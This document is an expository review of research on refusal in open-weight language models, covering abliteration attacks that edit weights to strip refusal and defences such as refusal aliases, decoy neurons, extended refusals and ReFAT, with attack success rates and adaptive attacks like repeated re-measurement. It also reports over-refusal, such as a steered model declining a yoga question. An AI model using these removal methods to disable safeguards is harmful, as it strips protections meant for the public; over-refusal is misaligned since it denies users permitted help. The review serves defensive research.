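# Hiding and hardening AI safety mechanisms against attackers who hold the weights

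## Where refusal sits inside a model and who can reach it

Large language models can answer questions on almost any subject, including how to make a weapon or break into a computer. Their developers therefore train them to decline some requests, which researchers call refusal. Refusal depends on the same stored numbers, called weights, as the model's grammar and arithmetic, and anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. By altering them, people can often switch refusal off with little effort while the rest of the model keeps working. Some researchers have responded by trying to hide refusal inside the model, or to build it in so firmly that attackers either can't remove it or gain nothing by doing so.

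### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. It does this using its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same whatever a user types. While processing a text, the model computes temporary lists of numbers, called activations, at each stage.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For every token the model carries a running list of numbers through the stack, the residual stream. The list begins as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back:

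stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms what the stream already holds at that token. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible next token. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) examines a small OLMo 2 model in which the list has 2,048 entries and passes through 16 layers. Layers pass information to each other through this stream, so the weights divide into those that read from it and those that write to it. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) builds a defence on that division.

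A list of 2,048 numbers is a point in 2,048-dimensional space, so researchers speak of directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions among the entries, and a single number measures how much of that pattern an activation contains. Many concepts, including sentiment, truth and topic, appear to correspond to directions.

Developers train refusal into a model's weights late, after the model has learned from a huge body of text. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, including harmful requests paired with refusals. Fine-tuning may strengthen an existing tendency, since Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, cite findings that models refuse to some extent before this stage. The resulting refusals are short and similar. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly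 Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, show Llama-2-7B-Chat refusing questions about Wi-Fi snooping, organised shoplifting and other people's cryptocurrency wallets in almost the same words. They suspect that this uniformity gives refusal a concentrated, easily located signature in the activations.

Labunets offers a mechanism for that suspicion. Training corrects the model at each token of the desired reply, and the correction at the first token pushes the activations toward whatever produces that token. If every refusal in the training data opens with "I'm sorry", every correction pushes much the same way. Labunets measures the concentration by stable rank, roughly the number of directions that carry real weight in a set of vectors. For the opening tokens of the training refusals it has a simple form:

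stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the commonest token)

Identical openings give a value of 1, and four equally common openings give 4. In the OLMo model, more varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks deeper in the network and with refusals that were harder to suppress by removing one direction. This evidence comes from one model of about a billion parameters, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much of refusal in larger models the mechanism explains.

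### The refusal direction

The paper from which most later work on this subject descends is Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, where the model has processed the whole request and has not yet begun to answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

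r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

The difference exists at every layer, and for each of 13 open-weight chat models, they kept the version that controlled refusal best. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

Adding the refusal direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous. Removing the direction led models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests to answer many of them. An equivalent change to the weights made this effect permanent. This kind of attack is called abliteration. It edits a model's weights, without further training, so that the model can no longer use its refusal direction.

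Arditi and colleagues measured the edited models by attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a judge model counted as answered. The rate was 79% for Qwen 7B and 78% for Qwen 72B. For Llama-2 7B it was only 23% when the prompt began with the developer's standard safety instructions, but 80% without them. The higher figure is more relevant here because someone running the model privately can leave those instructions out. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics mostly changed by about a point or less. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by one to three and a half points in the largest model of each family. Editing a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than five dollars in computing.

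The paper presents the direction only as proof that one exists. It describes its extraction method as probably not the best one, and leaves open whether the direction represents refusal, harm or danger. Later work has taken up both the method and the question of what the direction represents. Meanwhile, abliteration has spread. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that abliterated copies of essentially every popular open-weight model appear within days of the model's release.

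### One direction or many

Averages find one direction per model by construction, which does not rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for any direction with two properties: adding more of it makes refusal steadily more likely, and removing it makes the model answer harmful requests while its behaviour on harmless ones stays the same. In models of the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families they found whole regions of such directions. The regions are cones. Take N basis directions at right angles to one another, and the cone contains every mixture

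λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal. As dimensions are added, more of the directions sampled from a cone control refusal poorly, and this happens at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones.

Two perpendicular refusal directions may still act through the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction of a perpendicular pair, the other weakened in later layers. They therefore required that removing either direction leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this stricter test. Each new one was less effective on its own than those found before it, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four together suppressed refusal more than removing the average-difference direction did.

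Because refusal relies on several independent mechanisms, a disguise that spoils only the average difference leaves other routes open to an attacker who runs a search. But those mechanisms also give a developer several places to keep refusal, and an attacker must do more work to find them all.

Joad and colleagues compared different kinds of refusal. Models decline requests that are dangerous, but also ones that are incomplete, require an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. The researchers computed a direction for each of 11 such categories in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Some pairs were close to unrelated.

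Adding any of these directions still had almost the same effect. It increased refusal of harmful requests and also over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The refusals varied in manner, from a moral objection to a terse statement of confusion. Removing the directions showed more of the difference between them. On a pooled set of requests that the models had refused, removing a single category's direction usually turned fewer than a quarter of the refusals into answers. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 87% of them into answers in Qwen, 81% in Gemma and 70% in Llama 3.

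Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into smaller, more interpretable features. The categories share a core of refusal features, and each adds features for its own topic and style. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals on safety grounds and reports a similar structure, in which both types share a commitment to decline that later takes a form specific to the type. The comparison used a small, controlled set of single questions, so it provides little evidence about long conversations.

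Variety alone would not conceal a refusal mechanism with a shared core. A developer could multiply the reasons and styles of refusal, but they would all still depend on the same component. An attacker who samples broadly would recover that component, while narrow sampling would give only a partial result, perhaps without the attacker noticing.

The two bodies of work conflict less than their titles suggest. Removing one well-chosen direction can disable most of a model's refusal behavior even where other directions exist. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) notes that finding many dimensions in how a model represents refusal does not show that an attacker must remove many of them. It also cites a study of Llama 3 8B in which one dominant direction governed refusal and smaller ones, such as role-play, modified it.

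### Harmfulness apart from refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the semantic question that Arditi and colleagues left open. It examines two Llama chat models and one Qwen model at two places in the prompt: the last token of the user's request and the last formatting token before the reply.

Harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused help distinguish how it represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal. At the end of the request, the activations for these cases grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the formatting tokens that follow, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Each position yields its own direction, and in Llama 2 the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

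The grouping shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues added a causal test. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, so that the right reply was "No" for a harmless request and "Certainly" for a harmful one. Pushing the activations of harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No". This suggests that the refusal direction represents declining a request more than judging it harmful.

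They also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer harmful requests they had not seen in training, while the internal harmfulness signal hardly changed.

Defenders can use the surviving signal to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on it that flagged 75% of the persuasively worded harmful requests that had got past Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained specially for such screening, flagged 18%. But a detector of this kind runs alongside the model, so someone with a private copy can leave it out. The signal also limits what a developer can hide. Attackers look for refusal by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, and refusal is only part of what separates the two. A developer who disguised every trace of refusal would still leave a marker of which requests are harmful,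 because the model needs one to refuse the right requests.

### Who can reach the weights

Most people who try to get around refusal only send prompts, which can influence the mechanism without access to the model's internals. In one small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues found that adding a seemingly nonsensical string to the end of a harmful request drew the model's attention away from the request and strongly suppressed the refusal direction. But people who only send prompts cannot inspect the mechanism, and on a hosted service the provider can screen their messages, keep records, close accounts and fix the weaknesses these users exploit.

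A white-box attacker can read and change the model's weights and internal activations. The attacker doesn't face the provider's screening, has unlimited attempts, and is unmonitored because, as Russinovich observes, developers receive nothing back from weights they have released. Labunets lists open models, theft and compromised insiders among the realistic routes to this position, and these routes differ in ways that matter for hiding safety mechanisms.

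People who download open weights are the largest group and need no special access. What they can obtain depends on what the developer has already released. Truong intends the method for models whose weights have never been public, because anyone with a copy from before the defence was added can simply attack that copy. Russinovich makes the same assumption. This assumption excludes every model already released, and a developer cannot recall a release that turns out to be badly protected. Weak protection also matters more as open-weight models become more capable, and Russinovich describes two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, as approaching the strongest proprietary systems.

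Someone who steals closed weights does not get the filters and monitoring that run on the developer's servers, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights. The thief may also have only one copy of the model and nothing to compare it with, which makes hidden safety mechanisms harder to find.

Insiders are the hardest attackers to defend against. An employee may have access to earlier checkpoints, the training data and the design of the defence. Even without the checkpoints, that employee is an adaptive attacker, one who knows which defence the developer used and adjusts the attack to it. Outsiders can do the same once the method is published, as the methods discussed here have been.

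### Editing the weights and training them further

White-box attackers have two main ways to change a model. Weight editing, of which abliteration is the best-known form, alters chosen weights directly. It needs harmful requests but no harmful answers, and Young says it takes a few hundred prompts and one graphics processor. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model further, either on examples of compliance or by rewarding compliance through reinforcement learning. It usually takes more computing power and some suitable data, though Russinovich cites work in which a handful of examples degraded refusal, and another method that needed only one unlabelled prompt.

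The distinction between fine-tuning and weight editing matters because a defence against one may do little against the other. According to Young's review, one form of weight editing still succeeded 79 to 98% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B when the model had defences designed for fine-tuning, compared with 99% with no defence. What counts as weight editing is also changing. Some newer edits don't use a refusal direction, and instead adjust the weights until harmful requests produce internal outputs like those of harmless ones. Young points out that defences built to mislead attackers' estimates of a refusal direction may lose their value if attackers stop estimating one.

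### Hard to find, hard to remove, useless once removed

Published defences have similar names but different aims. Some try to make refusal hard to find, as Truong does by replacing the refusal signal with random stand-ins. Others try to make it hard to remove, as Abu Shairah and colleagues do by training models to give longer, reasoned refusals in the hope of spreading the signal through the representation. Russinovich lets attackers remove refusal but tries to make the removal useless, by training the model so that its attacked version gives fluent answers with critical details wrong.

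A single test result may not distinguish between these aims. If a defended model still refuses after a standard attack, the attack may have missed the refusal mechanism, or hit it and failed to disable it. If it missed, the protection lasts only until an attacker targets the mechanism more accurately, and testing for this weakness requires an adaptive attacker. The attack success rate can also understate a defence. If a model answers every harmful request with a subtly wrong procedure, a judge who looks only for compliance would score the defence as a complete failure. Assessing this kind of defence requires checking whether the answers are correct.

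### The positions

Whether developers can hide or harden refusal so that attackers with the weights fail is still in dispute. So is the likely course of the attempt, which may turn into the kind of contest that software makers have long had with people who take programs apart to defeat their protections. Five positions compete:

- Developers should hide the refusal signal, because cheap attacks depend on locating it and will miss if they are misled.
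- Developers should spread refusal so widely through the model that cutting it out damages the abilities the attacker wants to keep.
- An attacker who holds the weights will win in the end, since unlimited measurement, retraining and retries will undo any safeguard that consists of weights.
- Developers should accept that refusal will be removed and train the model to give falsified answers once it is.
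- The thing to protect is the dangerous knowledge, by keeping it out of the model, or the weights themselves, by keeping them out of attackers' hands.

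## The case for hiding the refusal signal

Abliteration works only if the attacker estimates the refusal direction accurately. If the estimate is wrong, the edit removes something else and the model keeps refusing. Researchers who want to hide the refusal signal therefore try to make this estimate inaccurate.

Truong argues that earlier defences did not account for how easily attackers can extract the direction. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, also target the attacker's estimate of it. They say that people who strip refusal from open-weight models seldom retrain them, and instead run public tools that follow a standard procedure or download a copy that someone else has altered. They cite an audit that counted more than 8,600 altered models in public repositories, with tens of millions of downloads. A defence that made the standard procedure fail would stop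 many of the people who now rely on it. But one person who gets past the defence can publish the altered model, and the download figures suggest that many others would use it.

Hiding the refusal signal also takes less computing than retraining a model to resist abliteration. Developers release new models often, and other people fine-tune, merge and compress them. Retraining takes hours of computing for every version. The two methods described here edit a finished model's weights without fine-tuning it, and Muhamed and colleagues report that their edited model runs no slower than before.

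Muhamed and colleagues share Truong's assumption that the attacker has no undefended checkpoint. That assumption would often fail in one use they propose, in which hosting platforms protect models that other people upload, because the originals of many such models are already public.

### Refusal aliases

In Truong's method, Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases (AMRA), the weights that write to the residual stream output the refusal signal in a disguised form, and the later weights that read from the stream compensate for the change.

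The developer first finds the layers that matter by removing the refusal direction from one layer at a time and checking whether the model begins to answer harmful requests. Then, for each writing matrix in those layers, the developer compares its outputs on harmful and harmless requests and finds the pattern along which they differ most. Call this pattern r, with length 1, and draw a random vector a as its alias. The edit changes the matrix so that

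new output = old output − (r · old output) r + (r · old output) a

The term r · old output measures how much of the refusal pattern the output contains. If it contains three units, the edit takes out three units of r and puts in three units of a. The information about refusal stays in the stream, but it is now carried by a instead of r. For Gemma-2-9B, Truong's settings search selected four patterns per matrix, each with its own alias, while one was enough for Llama-3-8B.

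Later layers expect the old pattern and would misread the alias, so the developer corrects them. This involves running the model on the same prompts with and without the disguise and recording both versions of the stream. Each later reading matrix then becomes

new reader = old reader + old reader × M

where M converts a disguised stream into an estimate of what the disguise changed. The corrected reader adds that change back and computes roughly what it would have computed from the original stream. The correction covers only the strongest patterns in the stream, 8 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, so it is approximate.

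The writing stage also introduces errors. An activation rarely consists of the refusal pattern alone, and many harmless activations contain a little of it, so they also pick up a little of the alias. This adds noise to later computations. Truong acknowledges this and relies on the settings search to keep the noise small.

Truong applied standard abliteration to Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, estimating the refusal direction again on each defended model. On Llama, the refusal score after the attack was 5.69 without AMRA and 7.85 with it. On Gemma, it was −16.01 without AMRA and −1.31 with it. Measured from the scores before the attack, AMRA reduced the drop in refusal score by about 45% on Llama and 63% on Gemma.

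The practical effect of these gains is hard to judge because Truong doesn't define the scale. Higher scores indicate more refusal, but a score of 7.85 can't be converted into a share of harmful requests refused. The paper also gives rates of harmful answers, but these are about 2% even for the undefended models, so they appear to describe models before the attack. Truong reads the negative score on Gemma as a partial success for the attacker.

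The protection lowered Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.562 to 0.336, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 0.741 to 0.693. Llama lost 0.014 on GSM8K and less than 0.004 on MMLU. Truong attributes the difference to the use of four patterns per matrix on Gemma, which disturb the stream more than a single pattern does, and suggests that a better search might find settings that reduce accuracy less. In independent tests reported in *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that models protected by AMRA gave few harmful answers but often incoherent or evasive ones.

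AMRA does not strengthen refusal against an attacker who has already found the refusal signal. Truong suggests combining AMRA with methods that do, and notes that iterative searches or nonlinear probes might still find the hidden signal.

### Decoy neurons

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a larger decoy signal to the activations to mislead attackers who measure them. Russinovich proposes falsified answers, which instead mislead whoever reads the attacked model's output.

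The feed-forward part of each layer contains thousands of small units called neurons. In many current models, a neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, passes one through a gate that suppresses negative values, multiplies the two together, and writes the product back to the stream along a fixed direction. DDO takes over neurons that normally write very little, so the model loses little when they change jobs. It sets both readings to measure the refusal direction and points the output along a decoy direction u at right angles to it. If a is the amount of refusal signal the neuron reads, it now contributes

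s · β · a² · σ(βa) · u

Here s controls the strength of the output, β controls the strength of the gate, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With s and β both set to 1, a reading of 2 produces a decoy of about 3.5, a reading of 4 produces about 15.7, and a reading of −4 produces only about 0.3. Harmful requests tend to give high readings, so they produce large decoys, while most harmless requests produce small ones.

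The method changes very few neurons. Its main version for Llama-3-8B changes one per layer in layers 6 to 14 of the model's 32. The decoys need to be at or before the first layer on which refusal depends, because later ones can disrupt refusal itself. Muhamed and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B refused 93% of a set of harmful requests with early decoys, the same as without decoys, but only 68% with decoys inside the refusal layers.

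The developer can either overwrite a chosen neuron or add the decoy to what the neuron already does. Overwriting gives a stronger decoy, but some models tolerate it badly. On Mistral 7B, standard abliteration succeeded 42% of the time with overwritten neurons and 0% with added decoys. On GLM-4-9B, it succeeded 2% of the time with overwritten neurons and 48% with added decoys. Muhamed and colleagues found no simple rule that predicts which method will work, so the developer has to try both.

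### Training the decoys

The choice of decoy direction matters a great deal. DDO begins with random directions at right angles to refusal and improves them by training on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. All the model's original weights stay fixed during this training. It minimises the sum of four losses, which are penalties for unwanted behaviour:

- The refusal loss penalises the model for failing to refuse harmful prompts.
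- The retention loss penalises any change in its output on harmless prompts.
- The confusion loss simulates abliteration. It estimates the refusal direction on the current defended model, removes it, and penalises the difference between the model's outputs before and after.
- The first-token loss penalises the model if an opening such as "Sure" becomes more likely than an opening such as "Sorry" on a harmful prompt.

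Without the first-token loss, training can produce a model that begins by agreeing and then switches to a refusal mid-sentence. This behavior satisfies a penalty computed over the whole reply, but a model that has begun to agree often goes on to comply.

Muhamed and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured how often standard abliteration succeeded on Llama-3-8B. It succeeded 1.8% of the time against the full method, 43.2% without the confusion loss, 41.8% without the first-token loss, and 22.4% without the retention loss. Against untrained random decoys it still succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 85.1% on the undefended model. Most of the protection therefore comes from rehearsing the attack during training, so it is fitted to that attack.

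### How far a decoy turns the estimate

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the refusal signal an attacker's estimate can capture. Call the measured difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests the contrast. An attacker may remove one direction found in the contrast or several. Then

overlap with refusal ≤ (refusal signal in the contrast) / (strength of the weakest direction the attacker chose)

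An overlap of 0 means the chosen directions are all at right angles to refusal, and an overlap of 1 means they include a refusal direction. When the attacker removes only the average difference, the two sides are equal.

Suppose harmful requests carry, on average, 2 more units of refusal signal than harmless ones, and nothing else differs. The contrast is 2 units long, all refusal, so the overlap is 2/2 = 1. Adding a decoy of 10 units at right angles to the refusal signal changes the contrast to (2, 10), which has a length of √(2² + 10²), or about 10.2. The overlap falls to 2/10.2, or about 0.20, so the attacker's direction points about 79 degrees away from refusal.

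A defender needs several strong decoys against an attacker who removes several directions. A second result shows that spreading a fixed budget of decoy strength evenly over k directions weakens each decoy by a factor of √k, so a budget of 10 gives one decoy of strength 10 or four of strength 5. The decoys also have to vary separately from one request to the next, or the attacker can remove them all as a single direction. DDO makes them vary separately by giving groups of neurons slightly different readings of the refusal signal.

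The experiments broadly follow this trade-off. When the number of readings rose from one to four, an attack that removed one direction succeeded more often (27% of the time, up from 10%), while an attack that removed 16 directions succeeded less often (2%, down from 5%). However, in a separate test of the single-reading design, removing 16 directions succeeded 39% of the time, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

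### Why a large decoy is not enough

A small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. Suppose the decoy in the example is a constant shift, so every harmful request moves the activations by the same (2, 10). All of that movement lies along the direction the attacker estimated, so removing that direction erases both the decoy and the refusal signal. Harmful requests then become indistinguishable from harmless ones at that point in the model. A decoy of 100 would lower the overlap to 0.02, but removing the direction would still erase both.

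To link overlap to behaviour, Muhamed and colleagues explicitly assume that removing a direction raises compliance by at most a fixed multiple of that direction's overlap with refusal. The constant shift violates this assumption, because the overlap can shrink towards zero while the attack still works.

A decoy proportional to the refusal signal has the same weakness. Take two harmful requests, one with 1 unit of refusal and one with 3, and a decoy five times as large. The requests move the activations by (1, 5) and (3, 15), where the second number is the decoy. The average is still (2, 10), and both movements lie along it, so removing that direction cancels both. Muhamed and colleagues tried a linear defence of this kind, and abliteration succeeded 92% of the time once the attacker had measured the contrast on the defended model. When the defence rotated the refusal direction instead, abliteration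 still succeeded 68% of the time, because the attacker could measure the new direction.

The gate in DDO breaks the fixed proportion between the refusal signal and the decoy. If the decoy grows with the square of the refusal signal, the same two requests might move the activations by (1, 2) and (3, 18). The average is again (2, 10), but neither movement lies along that direction. Removing that direction leaves about 0.6 units of refusal on the first request and −0.6 on the second. The average remainder is still zero, as it always is when an attacker removes the difference between two averages.

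The gate thus prevents exact cancellation, but some requests may still lose their refusal signal. The gate also makes the decoy change under attack, because the attack alters what the neurons read. When an attack halves a strong refusal reading, the decoy shrinks to about a quarter of its size, so the attacked model no longer produces the contrast that the attacker measured. Whether refusal then survives depends on the later layers, which the overlap bound doesn't describe. The gap between random gated decoys (72.3%) and trained ones (1.8%) shows how much the result depends on training.

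AMRA's edit to the writing matrices is also linear, since it moves a fixed proportion of the refusal signal onto the alias. An attacker who measures again could in principle find the alias, which may partly explain AMRA's partial results. However, AMRA's corrections in many later layers make it more complicated than the linear defences that failed, and Muhamed and colleagues did not test AMRA.

### Results against standard attacks

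Muhamed and colleagues compared DDO on Llama-3-8B with defences that retrain the model. Circuit Breakers trains it to scramble its activations on harmful requests, RepBend trains it to reshape them, and ReFAT trains it to keep refusing when the refusal direction is missing. The table gives attack success rates for standard abliteration and for a public tool that automatically searches for an effective weight edit. The last two columns show how each model performed before any attack, measured by the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding requests it answered in full and its conversation quality on a scale from 1 to 10.

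| Version of Llama-3-8B | Standard abliteration | Automated tool | Harmless requests answered | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% | 7.89 |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% | 7.38 |
| DDO with repair | 1.0% | 22.3% | 99.2% | 7.56 |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% | 7.73 |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% | 7.69 |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% | 7.37 |

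The repair removes a separate direction associated with over-refusal. Even without the repair, DDO does about as well as the best retrained models against standard abliteration. The automated tool is a harder test. It made 200 attempts on each model, which took 30 to 60 minutes on one graphics processor, and the table shows the most successful attempt. The tool defeats ReFAT almost completely. DDO still resists it fairly well, but RepBend does much better. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that retraining entangles refusal with many weights, while a small edit is easier for such a tool to isolate.

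DDO also kept the success rate of standard abliteration at or below 8% on five models from other families, where it had been 67 to 91% without a defence, and on seven further models. The results on Mistral 7B are harder to interpret. Before any attack, a search found typical refusal phrases in 58% of the original model's replies to harmful requests but in only 18% of the defended model's. Yet judges found that compliance with direct harmful requests had fallen from 41% to 6%. The two measurements use different scoring, so the defended model may refuse in unusual words, or may give replies that neither refuse nor help.

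One run of DDO takes about two minutes on a single A100 graphics processor. The retrained defences took between one and 15 hours per run, hence the claim that DDO is 30 to 450 times faster. Tuning DDO took another 30 runs for each of the main models, or about an hour per model. On the five other model families, the researchers trained the rival defences themselves and tried only three to five settings of each, so those defences may have performed below their best. All these results come from DDO's developers. Brugere and colleagues finished testing abliteration defences before DDO appeared, so their tests did not include it.

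### Attackers who adapt

Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker knows DDO is present, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when opponents know how it works. They exclude attackers who fine-tune the model, arguing that most people who remove refusal use methods that need no training.

Collecting more data doesn't help such an attacker much. When the researchers increased the number of prompts used for the estimate from 32 to 1,024 of each kind, attack success stayed between 6% and 12%. More samples reduce random error, but the decoy shifts every sample of harmful requests in a similar direction. Searching for the altered neurons and switching them off helped somewhat more, but attack success remained below the undefended level. The search relied on the estimate that the decoy had corrupted, so the altered neurons didn't stand out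 from the highest-scoring ordinary ones.

Repeated measurement was much more effective. The attacker removes the estimated direction, measures the contrast again on the altered model, and repeats the process. Eight rounds take 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Against a version of DDO with eight different readings, designed to resist this attack, the success rate rose from 0% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. Against a second tuning of the same version, it reached 75%. The highest rate against the undefended model was 73%, so by this measure the protection was largely or entirely gone.

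The researchers reply that retrained defences degrade in much the same way. RepBend reached 58%, ReFAT 60% and Circuit Breakers 75%. This is a fair answer to anyone who would spend hours retraining a model for the same purpose, but it shows only that the retrained defences in the comparison fail too, not that hiding works against a persistent attacker.

Their better argument is that each round of the attack removes more of the stream and leaves the attacker with a more damaged model. Muhamed and colleagues propose counting only attacks that leave the model's quality above some minimum, and we can calculate this from their round-by-round results. The next table shows the highest success rate among attacked copies with a conversation quality of at least 7, with at least 6, and with no minimum.

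| Version of Llama-3-8B | Quality at least 7 | Quality at least 6 | Any quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| DDO, eight readings | 28% | 65% | 65% |
| DDO, second tuning | 31% | 52% | 75% |
| RepBend | 43% | 58% | 58% |
| Circuit Breakers | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| ReFAT | no such copy | no such copy | 60% |

DDO looks much stronger if attackers insist on a quality of 7, but its advantage shrinks or disappears if they accept 6. ReFAT does best on this measure, since its quality collapses under attack and an attacker never obtains a usable copy. The researchers criticise it for that collapse, but its real drawback is that it refuses many more harmless requests from ordinary users.

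The figures come from one model and one judge of harmfulness, and the quality scores are erratic. RepBend's score rose from 4.0 after the first round to 8.3 after the second. The quality scores also measure general conversation, so they don't show whether a damaged model can still give accurate harmful instructions. The loss of quality would probably matter to someone who wants to publish a general-purpose assistant without refusals, but it may not matter to someone who wants one dangerous procedure.

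## The case for spreading refusal through the model

Disguises and decoys protect refusal only until an attacker finds the mechanism behind it. That mechanism is still a small part of the model that does little else, so the attacker can then remove it with almost no damage to the model's other abilities. Some researchers therefore try to make refusal depend on the same structure as the model's useful abilities, so that an attacker who tried to remove it would either fail or damage those abilities.

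Spreading refusal through the model, known as entanglement, would give stronger protection than concealment because refusal would be hard to remove even for an attacker who knew exactly where it was. Entanglement requires retraining, but some of this training also makes models harder to manipulate with prompts, which benefits hosted services too.

### Longer, reasoned refusals

Abu Shairah and colleagues tried to spread refusal through the model by changing the text of refusals. They collected 4,289 harmful requests and had GPT-4o write a three-part reply to each: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. In their example, a request for phishing techniques receives a general description of email spoofing, followed by a refusal and an explanation of the harm phishing does. They added 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers and fine-tuned three models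 on the combined set.

To attack each model, they computed candidate refusal directions at different layers and prompt positions and removed each one in turn. They reported the direction that reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. They used MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to measure how much ability the models with extended refusals lost.

| Model | Refusal after attack, ordinary version | Refusal after attack, extended version | Coherent replies after attack, extended version | MMLU before and after attack, extended version |
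|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4, 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0, 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6, 54.4 |

The attack lowered refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points in the ordinary models and by 3 to 9 in the extended ones. All the ordinary models stayed fully coherent, but none of the extended ones did. The more that removing a direction reduced refusal, the more it tended to lower MMLU scores and make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become intertwined with the model's general abilities.

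The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model doesn't fit this explanation well. After the attack, it still refused 91% of harmful requests, yet it had lost half a point on MMLU and almost no coherence. An attack that hit an entangled refusal mechanism should have done more damage, so this one probably missed the mechanism.

The structure of the replies may explain this. The attack measures activations on the prompt, before the model starts its reply. At that point, an ordinary model is about to refuse, but an extended model is about to write a neutral overview and will refuse explicitly several sentences later. Training may therefore have moved part of the decision to refuse later in the reply. An attacker could look for it there, but Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only directions measured on prompts.

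They also measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Abliteration reduced this distance by 26 to 38% in the ordinary models and by 10 to 18% in the extended ones. They conclude that the extended models keep refusing because they can still distinguish the two kinds of prompt. The Llama results count against this explanation. After the attack, the distance was 83 in the ordinary Llama, which answered most harmful requests, and 61 in the extended one, which refused most of them. Distances in separately trained models may not be comparable, but a model can evidently comply with harmful prompts even when their activations are far from those for harmless prompts.

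The refusal rates may also be slightly too high. A judge model classified replies as safe or unsafe, so it could have counted an incoherent reply as a refusal. A second judge gave similar rates of 89 to 95%.

### Training under simulated removal

Developers can also simulate the attack during training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) did this with ReFAT, described in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They first found that four prompt-only attacks all pushed the model's activations away from refusal, and that restoring the usual amount of refusal signal made the attacks largely ineffective. Removing the refusal direction during training could therefore simulate many attacks with little computation.

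ReFAT fine-tunes a model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. For a fraction p of the harmful examples, it removes the refusal direction from the activations and still trains the model to refuse. The training minimises

p × (refusal loss with the direction removed) + (1 − p) × (refusal loss with the direction present) + (loss on harmless requests)

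Training cannot lower the first term by using the missing direction, so it has to base refusal on something else. The refusal direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT remeasures it every four training steps. This should also make training less likely to move refusal to a new direction that the same measurement would find.

After this training, the success rate of removing the refusal direction fell from 53% to 10% on Llama 3 8B, from 86% to 21% on Mistral 7B and from 93% to 19% on Gemma 7B. MMLU scores changed by less than a point. Under attack, the trained Llama often opened in the friendly tone of a model about to comply, then refused. Some prompt attacks still worked, particularly when they led the model to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest measuring the direction on more varied language.

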